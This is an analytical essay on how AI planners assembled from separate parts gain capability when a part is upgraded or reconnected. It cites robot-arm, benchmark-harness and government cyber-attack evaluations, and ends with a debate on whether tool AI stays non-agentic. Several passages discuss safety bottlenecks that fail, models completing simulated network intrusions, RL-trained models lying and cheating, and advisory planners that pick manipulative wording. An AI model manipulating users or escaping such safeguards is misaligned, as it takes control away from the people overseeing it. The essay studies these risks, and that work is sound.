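Sinha and colleagues explicitly assume that accuracy is constant, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy, since models made more mistakes once earlier mistakes were in their context. If errors cluster, more long plans can succeed than if the same average number of errors were spread independently. Suppose the hospital's world model is right at every step in ordinary months and wrong throughout a shortage. An average accuracy of 95% could then mean that 95% of long plans work, but the 5% that fail would be the plans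 for shortages, which the hospital bought the planner to handle.

Many errors are also small instead of fatal. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound for this case. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and the model magnifies any existing error by at most a factor L per step, the error after K steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹).

Suppose the hospital's stock forecast is off by up to 2 vials a day. If L = 1, the error after 20 days is at most 40 vials, and a model five times as accurate would take 100 days to reach that bound. If L = 1.1, perhaps because a late delivery sets off panic buying that delays the next one, the bound after 20 days is about 115 vials, and the better model reaches it after about 36 days. The same upgrade therefore extends the planner's reach by 80 days when L = 1 but by only about 16 days when L = 1.1.

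A world model's accuracy on single steps can also be a poor guide to how well it plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that the least accurate of three world models planned best over long horizons.

#### A better proposer

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the old proposer's plans is good, and the search samples 1,000 of them. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If 1 in 100 of the new proposer's plans is good, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.9%. The old proposer would need 100,000 samples to do as well, so this upgrade is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, or about 6.6 bits.

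This calculation assumes that the new proposer finds a good plan 1 time in 100 on every problem. It might instead find one 1 time in 50 in half of all shortages and never in the other half. Its average rate would still be 1 in 100, but no number of samples could raise its chance of success above 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a language model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply a 96% chance of success within ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. The measured rates for each problem implied 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of them.

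#### A stricter checker

Some scorers, called checkers here, only accept or reject a plan. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is good, and a checker accepts every good plan and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it accepts 100 good ones and 990 bad ones, so only 9% of the accepted plans are good. If the false acceptance rate falls to 0.1%, the checker accepts the same 100 good plans and about 10 bad ones, and the good share rises to 91%.

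The hospital probably can't get the same improvement by running the old checker three times and keeping only plans that pass every time, because a plan that fools a checker once will often fool it again. If the errors were independent, a bad plan would pass all three checks with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, the same rate as with the new checker, but if the errors repeat perfectly, the extra runs achieve nothing. Using a different checker may not help much either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight LLM judges.

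### Why the gains multiply

Iyengar writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. For a planner that acts, the formula needs a third factor, the probability that the plan works as predicted.

The four upgrades above fit into one formula. Let p be the share of good plans, f the checker's false acceptance rate and n the number of samples. The checker accepts a share s = p + f(1 − p) of all plans. If the planner picks one accepted plan at random, Iyengar's formula gives the probability that it picks a good one as

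(p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of accepted plans that are good, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. Multiplying by the probability that all 20 predictions hold gives the planner's overall chance of success. With 1,000 samples and the old and new parts from the examples above, the results are:

| Proposer | Checker | World model | Chance of success |
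|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 0.04% |
| old | old | new | 0.08% |
| old | new | old | 2.2% |
| new | old | old | 3.3% |
| old | new | new | 5.0% |
| new | old | new | 7.5% |
| new | new | old | 33% |
| new | new | new | 74% |

The new world model multiplies the chance of success by about 2.3 wherever it is installed. This adds less than 0.05 percentage points in the weakest planner, which no ordinary test would detect, but about 42 points in the planner with the new proposer and checker.

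One weak part can hide the strength of the others. A developer who tests the new world model and checker with the old proposer gets a planner that fails 95% of the time, and may reasonably conclude that it can't do much. If someone then replaces the proposer, the chance of success rises from 5% to 74%. Most of what the planner needed was already in the world model and checker, but the old proposer rarely produced a good plan for them to select.

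The hospital's planner changed in much the same way. It lacked only the buy-up plan, so replacing one part raised its steering power from 2 bits to 10.

The gains from upgrading different parts do not always multiply exactly. In the weakest planner, the new proposer alone multiplies the chance of success by about 90, and the new checker alone by about 60. Together they cannot multiply it by 5,400, because that would take it past 100%. Their gains partly overlap, because when a higher share of the proposed plans are good, a higher share of the plans an unreliable checker accepts are good too.

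Upgrading one part can also change another part's error rate. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed tests more often. Suppose a proposer upgrade raises the share of good plans from 1% to 10%, and the old checker still accepts every good plan and 10% of the bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are good would then rise from 9% to 53%. But if the new proposer's bad plans are more plausible and the checker accepts 30% of them, that share would rise only to 27%. A developer who measured the checker's error rate with the old proposer would overestimate the improvement.

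### When an upgrade changes almost nothing

The same formula shows when an upgrade is nearly worthless. With the new proposer and the old checker, 1 plan in 100 is good and the checker accepts 10% of the bad ones. Increasing the number of samples from 50 to a million raises the planner's chance of selecting a good plan from 9.1% to only 9.2%. Almost all the extra compute goes into finding more plans that the checker cannot tell apart.

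*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this ceiling to argue that compute cannot always replace a better model. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model cannot match it by trying again, however large its budget. The argument does not apply when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In that case, more samples can keep helping as long as the proposer has some chance of producing a correct answer.

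The old hospital proposer is an even simpler bottleneck because it proposes only reorder rules. A million of its plans would not include a buy-up, so the best predicted result would stay at about 350 days. The log₂(n + 1) formula still gives 20 bits for a million plans, but only relative to other reorder rules.

Sometimes factors outside the planner limit its steering power. The new planner already has the drug in stock on 364 days out of 365, so further upgrades could add only one day. A better proposer cannot obtain the drug if every wholesaler in the region has run out.

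As a safety measure, a builder could deliberately keep one part weak so that it acts as a bottleneck, for instance by allowing only proposers that vary dates and quantities. This works well in the calculation because a factor close to zero keeps the product close to zero. But it depends on no other part being able to do the weak part's job, and on nobody replacing the weak part later. The second condition is hard to rely on, because replacing the weakest part would improve the planner most.

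### What a new connection adds

Every improvement so far has come from a better part or more compute. Recombining parts can provide what upgrading a single part cannot, such as information about what has actually happened.

Touchette and Lloyd give a small example in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. A switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that cannot observe the switch achieves nothing, because both actions leave it equally likely to be on or off. A more thorough search over the two actions would not help, and neither would a perfect model of what flipping does. If a new connection lets the controller observe the switch before acting, it can always put the switch in the desired position. That connection alone removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch's final position.

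They prove a general limit for such cases:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the uncertainty that a controller with feedback can remove, ΔH_open is the most that one without feedback can remove, and I(X; C) is the information the controller gains by observing the system. Each bit of observation therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty. A longer version, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies that ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without feedback across all starting distributions, not just the system's actual one.

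Bits of uncertainty removed are not the same as bits of steering power, because a controller that reliably turns a switch the wrong way also removes uncertainty. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that a bit of observation doesn't add a fixed amount of steering power. Suppose one of two buttons turns on twenty switches and the other sets them all at random. Success means having all twenty on, which is worth 20 bits. A planner that picks a button blindly gets about 10 bits on average. If a light shows which button turns all the switches on, the planner gets 20. The light provides one bit of information but adds about ten bits of steering power, and with forty switches it would add about twenty.

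Feedback can also make up for a poor world model. The planner with 95% accuracy per step had a 0.6% chance of predicting a 100-step plan correctly. Suppose it now observes the real stock every five steps and replans, as in steps 6 and 7 of the loop. It makes at least one error in 23% of these five-step blocks. If it repairs the damage in 95% of those cases, its chance of getting through all 100 steps is about 80%. Upgrading the world model to 99% accuracy per step without adding feedback raised the chance of success to only 37%. The result depends on the repair rate, and a hospital cannot repair a missed dose by ordering more the next day. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists regularly returning to observed evidence as one of several useful remedies for growing prediction errors, but says that none of them removes the problem.

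Memory lets the planner keep what it learns from feedback. Suppose a plan consists of six choices with ten options each, and only one of the million combinations works. Trying ten random plans provides about log₂(11) = 3.5 bits of steering power. But if each real attempt reveals which of the six choices were right, and the scaffold stores the answers, the planner can find the working combination in at most ten attempts, which provides about 20 bits. Without memory, it could not combine what it learned from different attempts. The calculation assumes that each choice can be right or wrong separately. If an attempt reveals only that the whole plan failed, memory merely prevents the planner from trying the same plan twice.

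Tools work differently, because they extend what the planner can do. If the hospital's planner can only print plans that nobody reads, it has no steering power over the drug supply, even if its predictions are perfect. Connecting it to the ordering system immediately puts all its existing ability into effect. A new tool can sometimes also replace feedback. If the controller in Touchette and Lloyd's example could force the switch on, instead of only flipping it, it would not need to check the switch's position first.

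Combining two models can improve a planner's predictions even when each model is worse than the other at something. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second, coarser world model to a robot planner. The detailed model needs up to 16 chained predictions to look two seconds ahead, while the coarse one needs only one. The detailed model is more accurate over short periods and the coarse one over longer periods, so the planner uses the coarse model to set the general direction and the detailed one to choose the next movements. Testing either model alone would not reveal the benefit of combining them.

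## What experiments with swapped parts have found

Researchers have measured the effect of an upgrade by replacing one part of a working planner, leaving the others unchanged, and counting how often the planner then succeeds. In experiments with robot arms, board games and LLMs, replacing one part often changed the success rate a great deal, but few of these planners were built entirely from clearly non-agentic parts.

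### A video predictor that controls a robot arm

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta built a planner for a robot arm that broadly follows his 2022 design. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the planner's world model in two stages. In the first, they hid patches of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict what was missing. The network predicts a *representation* rather than pixels. A representation is a long list of numbers that an encoder computes from the image, and it can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the position of every blade of grass.

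In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor learned to predict the next representation from the current one and the arm's movement. The training data did not include rewards, the name of the task, or whether an attempt succeeded.

To use the planner, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The scorer rates a sequence of movements a₁, …, a_T by

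E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where s is the arm's position, z the representation of the current camera image, P the predicted representation after T movements, and z_goal the representation of the photograph. A lower E means that the predicted scene looks more like the goal. The search draws many movements at random, keeps those with the lowest E, draws the next batch near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the first movement and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

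Assran and colleagues then put another world model into the same loop. Cosmos is a video generator that had learned from 20 million hours of video, and they fine-tuned it on the same collection of robot data. Both planners used the same search method and the same type of graphics processor, and looked one movement ahead. These are the success rates over ten trials of each task:

| Task | With Cosmos | With V-JEPA 2-AC |
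|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |

With only ten trials, the difference in reaching could easily be luck. The difference in placing a cup is too large for that.

The swap also changed the speed and size of the search. Cosmos has to generate video for every candidate, so it needed four minutes to choose one movement from 80 candidates per round. V-JEPA 2-AC compared 800 per round in 16 seconds, which makes it 150 times as fast per candidate. The comparison does not show how much of its advantage may come from the larger search rather than from more accurate predictions. In practice, an upgrade would usually bring both, since a faster world model lets the search compare more plans in the same time.

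The scorer, E, changed as well, because it measures distance in the world model's own representation. A developer who upgrades the world model in such a planner therefore also changes how the planner measures a plan's closeness to the goal. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that this distance may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal, for instance when success depends on an object's position and orientation. Their method, SCALE, changes the geometry of the representation, and it raised planning success over an earlier model across several search procedures.

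People also did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the planner moved from one to the next on a fixed schedule. The experiment therefore does not show that the planner could divide a task into stages by itself. People also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. Assran and colleagues say longer plans remain difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

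This is still the clearest evidence for the first three premises together. Nobody trained any part on reward, and neither the predictor nor the search could move a cup on its own. The assembled planner put the cup where the photograph showed it in eight of ten trials, but never did so with the other world model.

### Many world models in one loop

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test bed for this kind of comparison. It runs the usual planning loop, with a world model that generates the images the robot would see under each plan. A layer of code translates each plan into the input a given world model accepts, such as a text description or a camera path, so the researchers could swap world models without rebuilding the loop.

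They also tried more than one proposer, so readers can check whether the value of one part depends on another. The stronger proposer in each pair below is a vision-language model (VLM), an LLM that also accepts images. In the last column, every proposer also has the same kind of world model, a video generator called SVD that the researchers had fine-tuned on examples of actions and their results. All the tasks were simulated.

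| Task | Proposer | Success without world model | Success with SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | Simple rules | 39.0% | 60.6% |
| | VLM | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Find the spot shown in a photograph | Simple rules | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| | VLM | 35.4% | 43.1% |
| Move objects with an arm | Small motion network | 24.0% | 44.7% |
| | VLM | 44.5% | 46.5% |

In the last section's formula, a better world model added the most percentage points to the strongest planner. In these experiments, adding a world model helped the weaker planner more on all three tasks. On the first, it added 22 points to the weaker planner and 11 to the stronger one. This is probably because a world model helps by exposing bad plans, and a good proposer makes fewer of them. The two cases also differ somewhat, because the formula replaced one world model with another, while the experiments added one to planners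 that had none.

These results bear on whether keeping a proposer weak works as a safety measure. On the first task, once both planners had a world model, the one with simple rules came within half a point of the one with the VLM, so its weak proposer no longer limited it. On the navigation task, the weak proposer still limited the planner, which scored 20.8% against 43.1% for the one with the VLM. A world model cannot select a plan that the proposer never suggests, so a weak proposer should work best as a safety measure where it cannot produce the dangerous plans at all. It is much less reliable where it produces them only rarely.

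Some upgrades did not improve the planner's performance. With each of five video generators that had not been fine-tuned on robot actions, the VLM planner's success rate at moving objects was 44.0% or 44.5%, compared with 44.5% without a world model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to model than a change of view.

### More search with the same parts

Board games provided some of the first precise measurements of how much extra search improves play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible future moves. Playing strength rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size,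 according to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

Jones also found that search during play could substitute for training, with a simple relationship between the amounts of each. This surprised him at first because search during play seemed to need so much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

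*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses Jones's data to isolate the effect of search size during play. All the programs it plots were trained with a search of 64 positions per move, so any difference in their strength comes from how much they search during play. Strength changed smoothly enough with search size that a fitted curve could predict results beyond the data used to fit it.

A year earlier, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) had found extra search much less useful. It tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model instead of being given the rules. Shallow search often did as well as deeper search. In unfamiliar situations after training, search helped only slightly, and only if the world model was highly accurate. Search helped most during training, when it produced better moves for the network to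 imitate.

The two results fit together fairly well. A Hex program searches with the exact rules, so a larger search examines more of the game's real possibilities, whereas a larger search with a faulty world model examines more possibilities that do not exist. Hamrick and colleagues also warn that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning. Their finding about training matters for inspection, because someone who removed MuZero's search after training might see little change. The network would already have learned from the search, much as LeCun's Mode-1 policy learns from Mode-2's plans.

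More recent planners also perform better with more search. In World-in-World, using the same world model but increasing the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 raised the success rate at identifying objects from 53.4% to 61.0%.

For LLMs, researchers usually count compute in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger token budgets than published tests normally allow, while keeping the scaffold and prompts the same. The gains are averages over the six models:

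| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Increase | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
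| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The gains were smallest on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro the budget less than doubled, so the result is weak evidence of what a tenfold increase would do. HealthBench scores barely changed over a 625-fold increase, so the length of the models' work probably didn't limit their scores there. The figure for FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied by ±11.0 points between models.

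The scoring also inflates the models' results. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and on every benchmark except HealthBench it received full credit if any of them was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. In Iyengar's terms, a correct candidate existed more often with larger budgets, but a planner in use would still have to select it.

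Telling the model whether each answer was correct made a large difference on one benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9.3 points without this feedback and 25.2 points with it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the researchers found no significant effect of the feedback on eventual success.

How much extra compute helped also depended on the LLM. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with a larger compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a small fixed budget increasingly understate what new models can do. A developer who compares two LLMs on a small budget may therefore underestimate how much the newer one would add to a planner with a large budget.

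### A new LLM on the same task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Models attempt a 32-step attack on it that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

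Both models could use up to 100 million tokens. They differ in many ways that Anthropic has not isolated, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing the whole LLM but not which change in training mattered. An LLM in such a system also fills several of the planner's roles at once. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for triggering alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

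Soon afterwards AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model's name had stayed the same, a developer who lists parts by name would not have recorded an upgrade.

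### One LLM in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the moves do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on these games in two scaffolds, which the foundation calls harnesses.

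The headline results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are 62.7% and 99.9%. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons before each move. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
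| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, these changes raised the score by 36 points and lowered the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning effort beat the Standard harness at maximum effort.

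In the hospital example's terms, this is a recombination, because ARC Prize used the same LLM in both and changed what the scaffold stored. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when the scaffold kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the 38.3% combines the effects of both changes, but ARC Prize's own later test of Astra also found an effect in the same direction.

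It is debatable whether the adapter adds an ability or the Standard harness takes one away. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Either way, testing a model in one scaffold can give a badly wrong estimate of what it can do when used in another.

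The scaffold's effect is also easy to confuse with the LLM's. TNW reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so replacing the LLM alone raised the score by about 55 points.

Much smaller changes to a scaffold can also affect performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in an agent based on OpenAI's coding program Codex. Instead of continuing until it had completed the task, the agent was to stop and report whenever it felt unsure. A script then replied that it should carry on, without giving any advice. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its effort setting. Scores also rose in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but hardly changed on command-line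 tasks.

Next, Rodionov had the script, instead of the LLM, decide when to restart a lost game. This closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the general agent and a scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3. The LLM already had the rule for restarting, so the script added no new information about the games. The agents in both experiments also used more compute, and Rodionov does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from that. Extra experience sometimes lowered scores. For example, GPT-5.5 scored lower on a maze after seven practice mazes than without them.

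### Which of these planners had non-agentic parts

The V-JEPA 2 planner is the only one in this section whose learned parts are clearly non-agentic. They predict representations of what the camera will see, and the planner has no goal until a person supplies one as a photograph. The doubt described earlier still applies to the search, because it chooses movements by their predicted effects, but the search is ordinary code and was not trained.

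World-in-World is a mixed case. Its video generators also only predict, but its best proposer is a VLM, and developers usually tune VLMs to give answers that people approve of. AlphaZero's network learned from the results of games it played against itself, so it already favours winning moves before any search begins.

It is also unclear whether the LLMs in these experiments were non-agentic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its outputs, which is one way a model could acquire goals. The results from AISI and ARC Prize show that replacing or reconnecting a part can greatly change a system's capability, but they do not show that non-agentic parts would have been enough to produce such a change. None of these experiments tested a pure text predictor, which might make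 less use of a better memory than Astra did.

Premise 3 has broad support, but the evidence for all three premises together comes mostly from experiments with one robot arm, with ten trials per task.

### Whether tests of the parts predicted the results

A developer could still rely somewhat on tests of a separate part if they predicted how a planner would behave after an upgrade. Experiments with world models suggest that this depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that the visual quality of a model's images did not predict success. *WorldArena* (2026) likewise reports that the two commercial video generators with the best visual scores showed only limited improvement on robot-specific measures.

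A better predictor was how closely the generated image matched what the robot saw after an action. World models with closer matches generally led to more success at identifying objects. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of studies.

The hospital's world model may predict deliveries very accurately on past records, because most weeks look alike and the hospital's orders hardly varied. That accuracy is little evidence that the model can predict what happens when the hospital orders ten times as much, and the upgraded proposer generates plans like that. A more useful test would check whether the forecasts change correctly when orders are unusual, though the hospital would have few past cases to check them against.

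Tests of separate skills only partly showed what Mythos Preview could do. According to the trade publication UC Today, AISI's results showed the model scoring about as well as its competitors on several levels of isolated security tasks. The difference was larger on the 32-step simulation. This can happen without any new ability, because raising the success rate per step from 90% to 96% would increase the chance of getting 32 steps right in a row from about 3% to 27%.

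AISI did find a jump on the isolated tasks when it measured them by how long they would take an expert. In February 2026 it had estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to show how far above the trend it was.

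Hex offers the best evidence that a planner's strength is predictable. Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength and found none, although he cautions that the game's simple rules may be the reason. The curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* predict the complete program's strength from its strength with other sizes of search, not from separate tests of the network and the search, so even in Hex somebody had to assemble the planner and measure it first.

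The largest changes from a new scaffold seem to have surprised the people who knew the parts best. OpenAI writes that it was puzzled by Sol's low scores until it examined the harness. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they solved, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to measure each part separately, publish a forecast for the assembled planner, and only then connect the new part. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they calculated their correlation after the robots had finished the tasks.

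## Whether parts stay non-agentic as they get stronger

The argument's first premise is that each part of a planner can be non-agentic. This is easy to accept for a program that forecasts drug deliveries from a few years of records, but less obvious for an LLM that can devise a plan nobody at the hospital had thought of. If an LLM that strong has to be an agent, the hospital installed an agent when it replaced its old proposer, and the danger may have come from that part alone. People have argued for well over a decade about whether very capable AI must be agentic, and most of their arguments apply to a planner's parts as well as to whole systems.

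### How a part could become an agent

A part could become an agent because its developers reward it for outcomes, because it imitates people who have goals, or because it develops a search of its own during training.

Training with rewards is the most direct way for a part to become agentic. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes how current LLMs first learn to imitate human text and then go through reinforcement learning. Developers reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and giving answers that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if it could still earn them. Bengio calls such systems goal-seeking. He uses the term as shorthand for this mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and doesn't claim that the systems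 are conscious.

A developer could do this to a planner's part by accident, through a change that would look like routine maintenance in its records. Suppose the company that maintains the hospital's planner logs each plan and the number of days in stock that followed, then retrains the proposer every month on the most successful tenth of plans. The proposer will drift towards whatever kinds of plan worked, including kinds that no reviewer has noticed. Nobody has given it a goal in words, but training now selects its outputs for their effects on the world, so it no longer fits the definition of a non-agentic part.

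Training a model to imitate people is a less certain way to keep it non-agentic. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, and Bengio argues that a model absorbs those goals through the patterns it learns from the text. The essayist Gwern once thought the danger from a tool's internal planning was mostly theoretical, but explains in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that GPT-3 changed that view. GPT-3, an early LLM, could convincingly play the part of an agent even though it had only learned to predict text.

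A model that predicts a ruthless buyer's emails need not be ruthless itself. It writes "buy up the region's stock" because such a buyer would probably write that next, and it would write something milder if the prompt quoted a timid buyer. It produces text because the text is likely, regardless of what the text would bring about, so it is still non-agentic. This offers little reassurance in practice, because the scaffold will place the same orders whether or not the model is agentic, and a stronger predictor imitates a determined planner better.

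The remaining way a part could become agentic is through a search inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses this possibility and calls it mesa-optimization. A network trained to predict a chess master's moves might predict them better by searching for good moves, so training for prediction alone could produce a search. That search would not make the network an agent in the sense used here, because it looks for the move the master would choose, whether or not anyone then plays it. The network would become an agent if the search ranked the network's outputs by what they would cause.

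Training could favour such a search if forecasts affect the events they predict. When the hospital's world model predicts a shortage, buyers who see the forecast may panic and cause one. If the company compares several versions of the model and keeps the one whose published forecasts came true most often, it will favour versions whose forecasts cause the predicted events. Comparing the versions on records from before anyone saw the forecasts would not have this effect. How a developer strengthens a part may therefore matter more than how strong the part becomes, provided that the safer methods can produce very strong parts.

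### A planner that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that parts can stay non-agentic as they get stronger. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he assessed a charity that worked on how to make a superintelligent agent safe, and objected that it had neglected a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The user can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

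Karnofsky compared two programs, an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely side effects and the alternatives to A. A tool version of the hospital's planner would run steps 1 to 4 of the loop and print the result.

The case assumes that intelligence involves considering and scoring possible actions before carrying any out. If programmers can separate these steps from execution, they can leave execution out. Karnofsky found this intuitive but was not highly confident of it. He also thought that a tool would have no reason to mislead its user, because its instructions do not include maximising P through what it displays.

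He answered several objections in advance. A tool that needs more data can explain what data to collect and why, and people can let it proceed without their review once it has proved reliable in that domain. Self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. If people race to build agents to gain power, he thought the right response was security measures to stop them.

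Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched a program that loops through all possible actions and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can check every action for a hard problem, so a planner needs shortcuts, and its answer will depend on them as well as on the objective. Finding good shortcuts can take a lot of intelligence. Researchers took about thirty years to work out that every Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and that some positions need all 20. A planner that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

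He also doubted that summarising is a simple step. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A developer might therefore make the user's understanding of the plan part of the program's objective. But the program would then choose explanations by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs, which is a form of steering. One of Karnofsky's readers had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

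Yudkowsky claimed that building a safe advisory planner takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both need a world model, a planning method and some way of working out what the user wants. He still allowed that advisory planners might turn out to be the best solution.

The best reply to the patient example is to separate the choice of plan from the choice of words. The post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* suggests that a tool-like design would do this, though its author admits that the more specific the design, the less credible the claim that most powerful AIs will be tools. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, offers a rule with a similar effect, under which the planner should score each plan by what would happen if people accepted it and leave out the probability that they will.

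Reordering when two weeks' stock is left, instead of one, adds 18 days in stock. Suppose a pharmacist approves this plan 50% of the time if the printout describes it plainly and 90% of the time if the wording is reassuring. A planner that scores expected results gives the plain version 0.5 × 18 = 9 days and the reassuring version 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 days, so the search picks the reassuring one. Under Drexler's rule both versions score 18, so reassuring wording doesn't raise the score.

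The rule does not help with the regional buy-up, which still comes first because it adds 32 days if the pharmacist accepts it. Drexler makes the general point that people still have to rely on good options and honest assessments of them. He also expects competition to favour manipulative advisers wherever customers choose the advice that appeals to them most.

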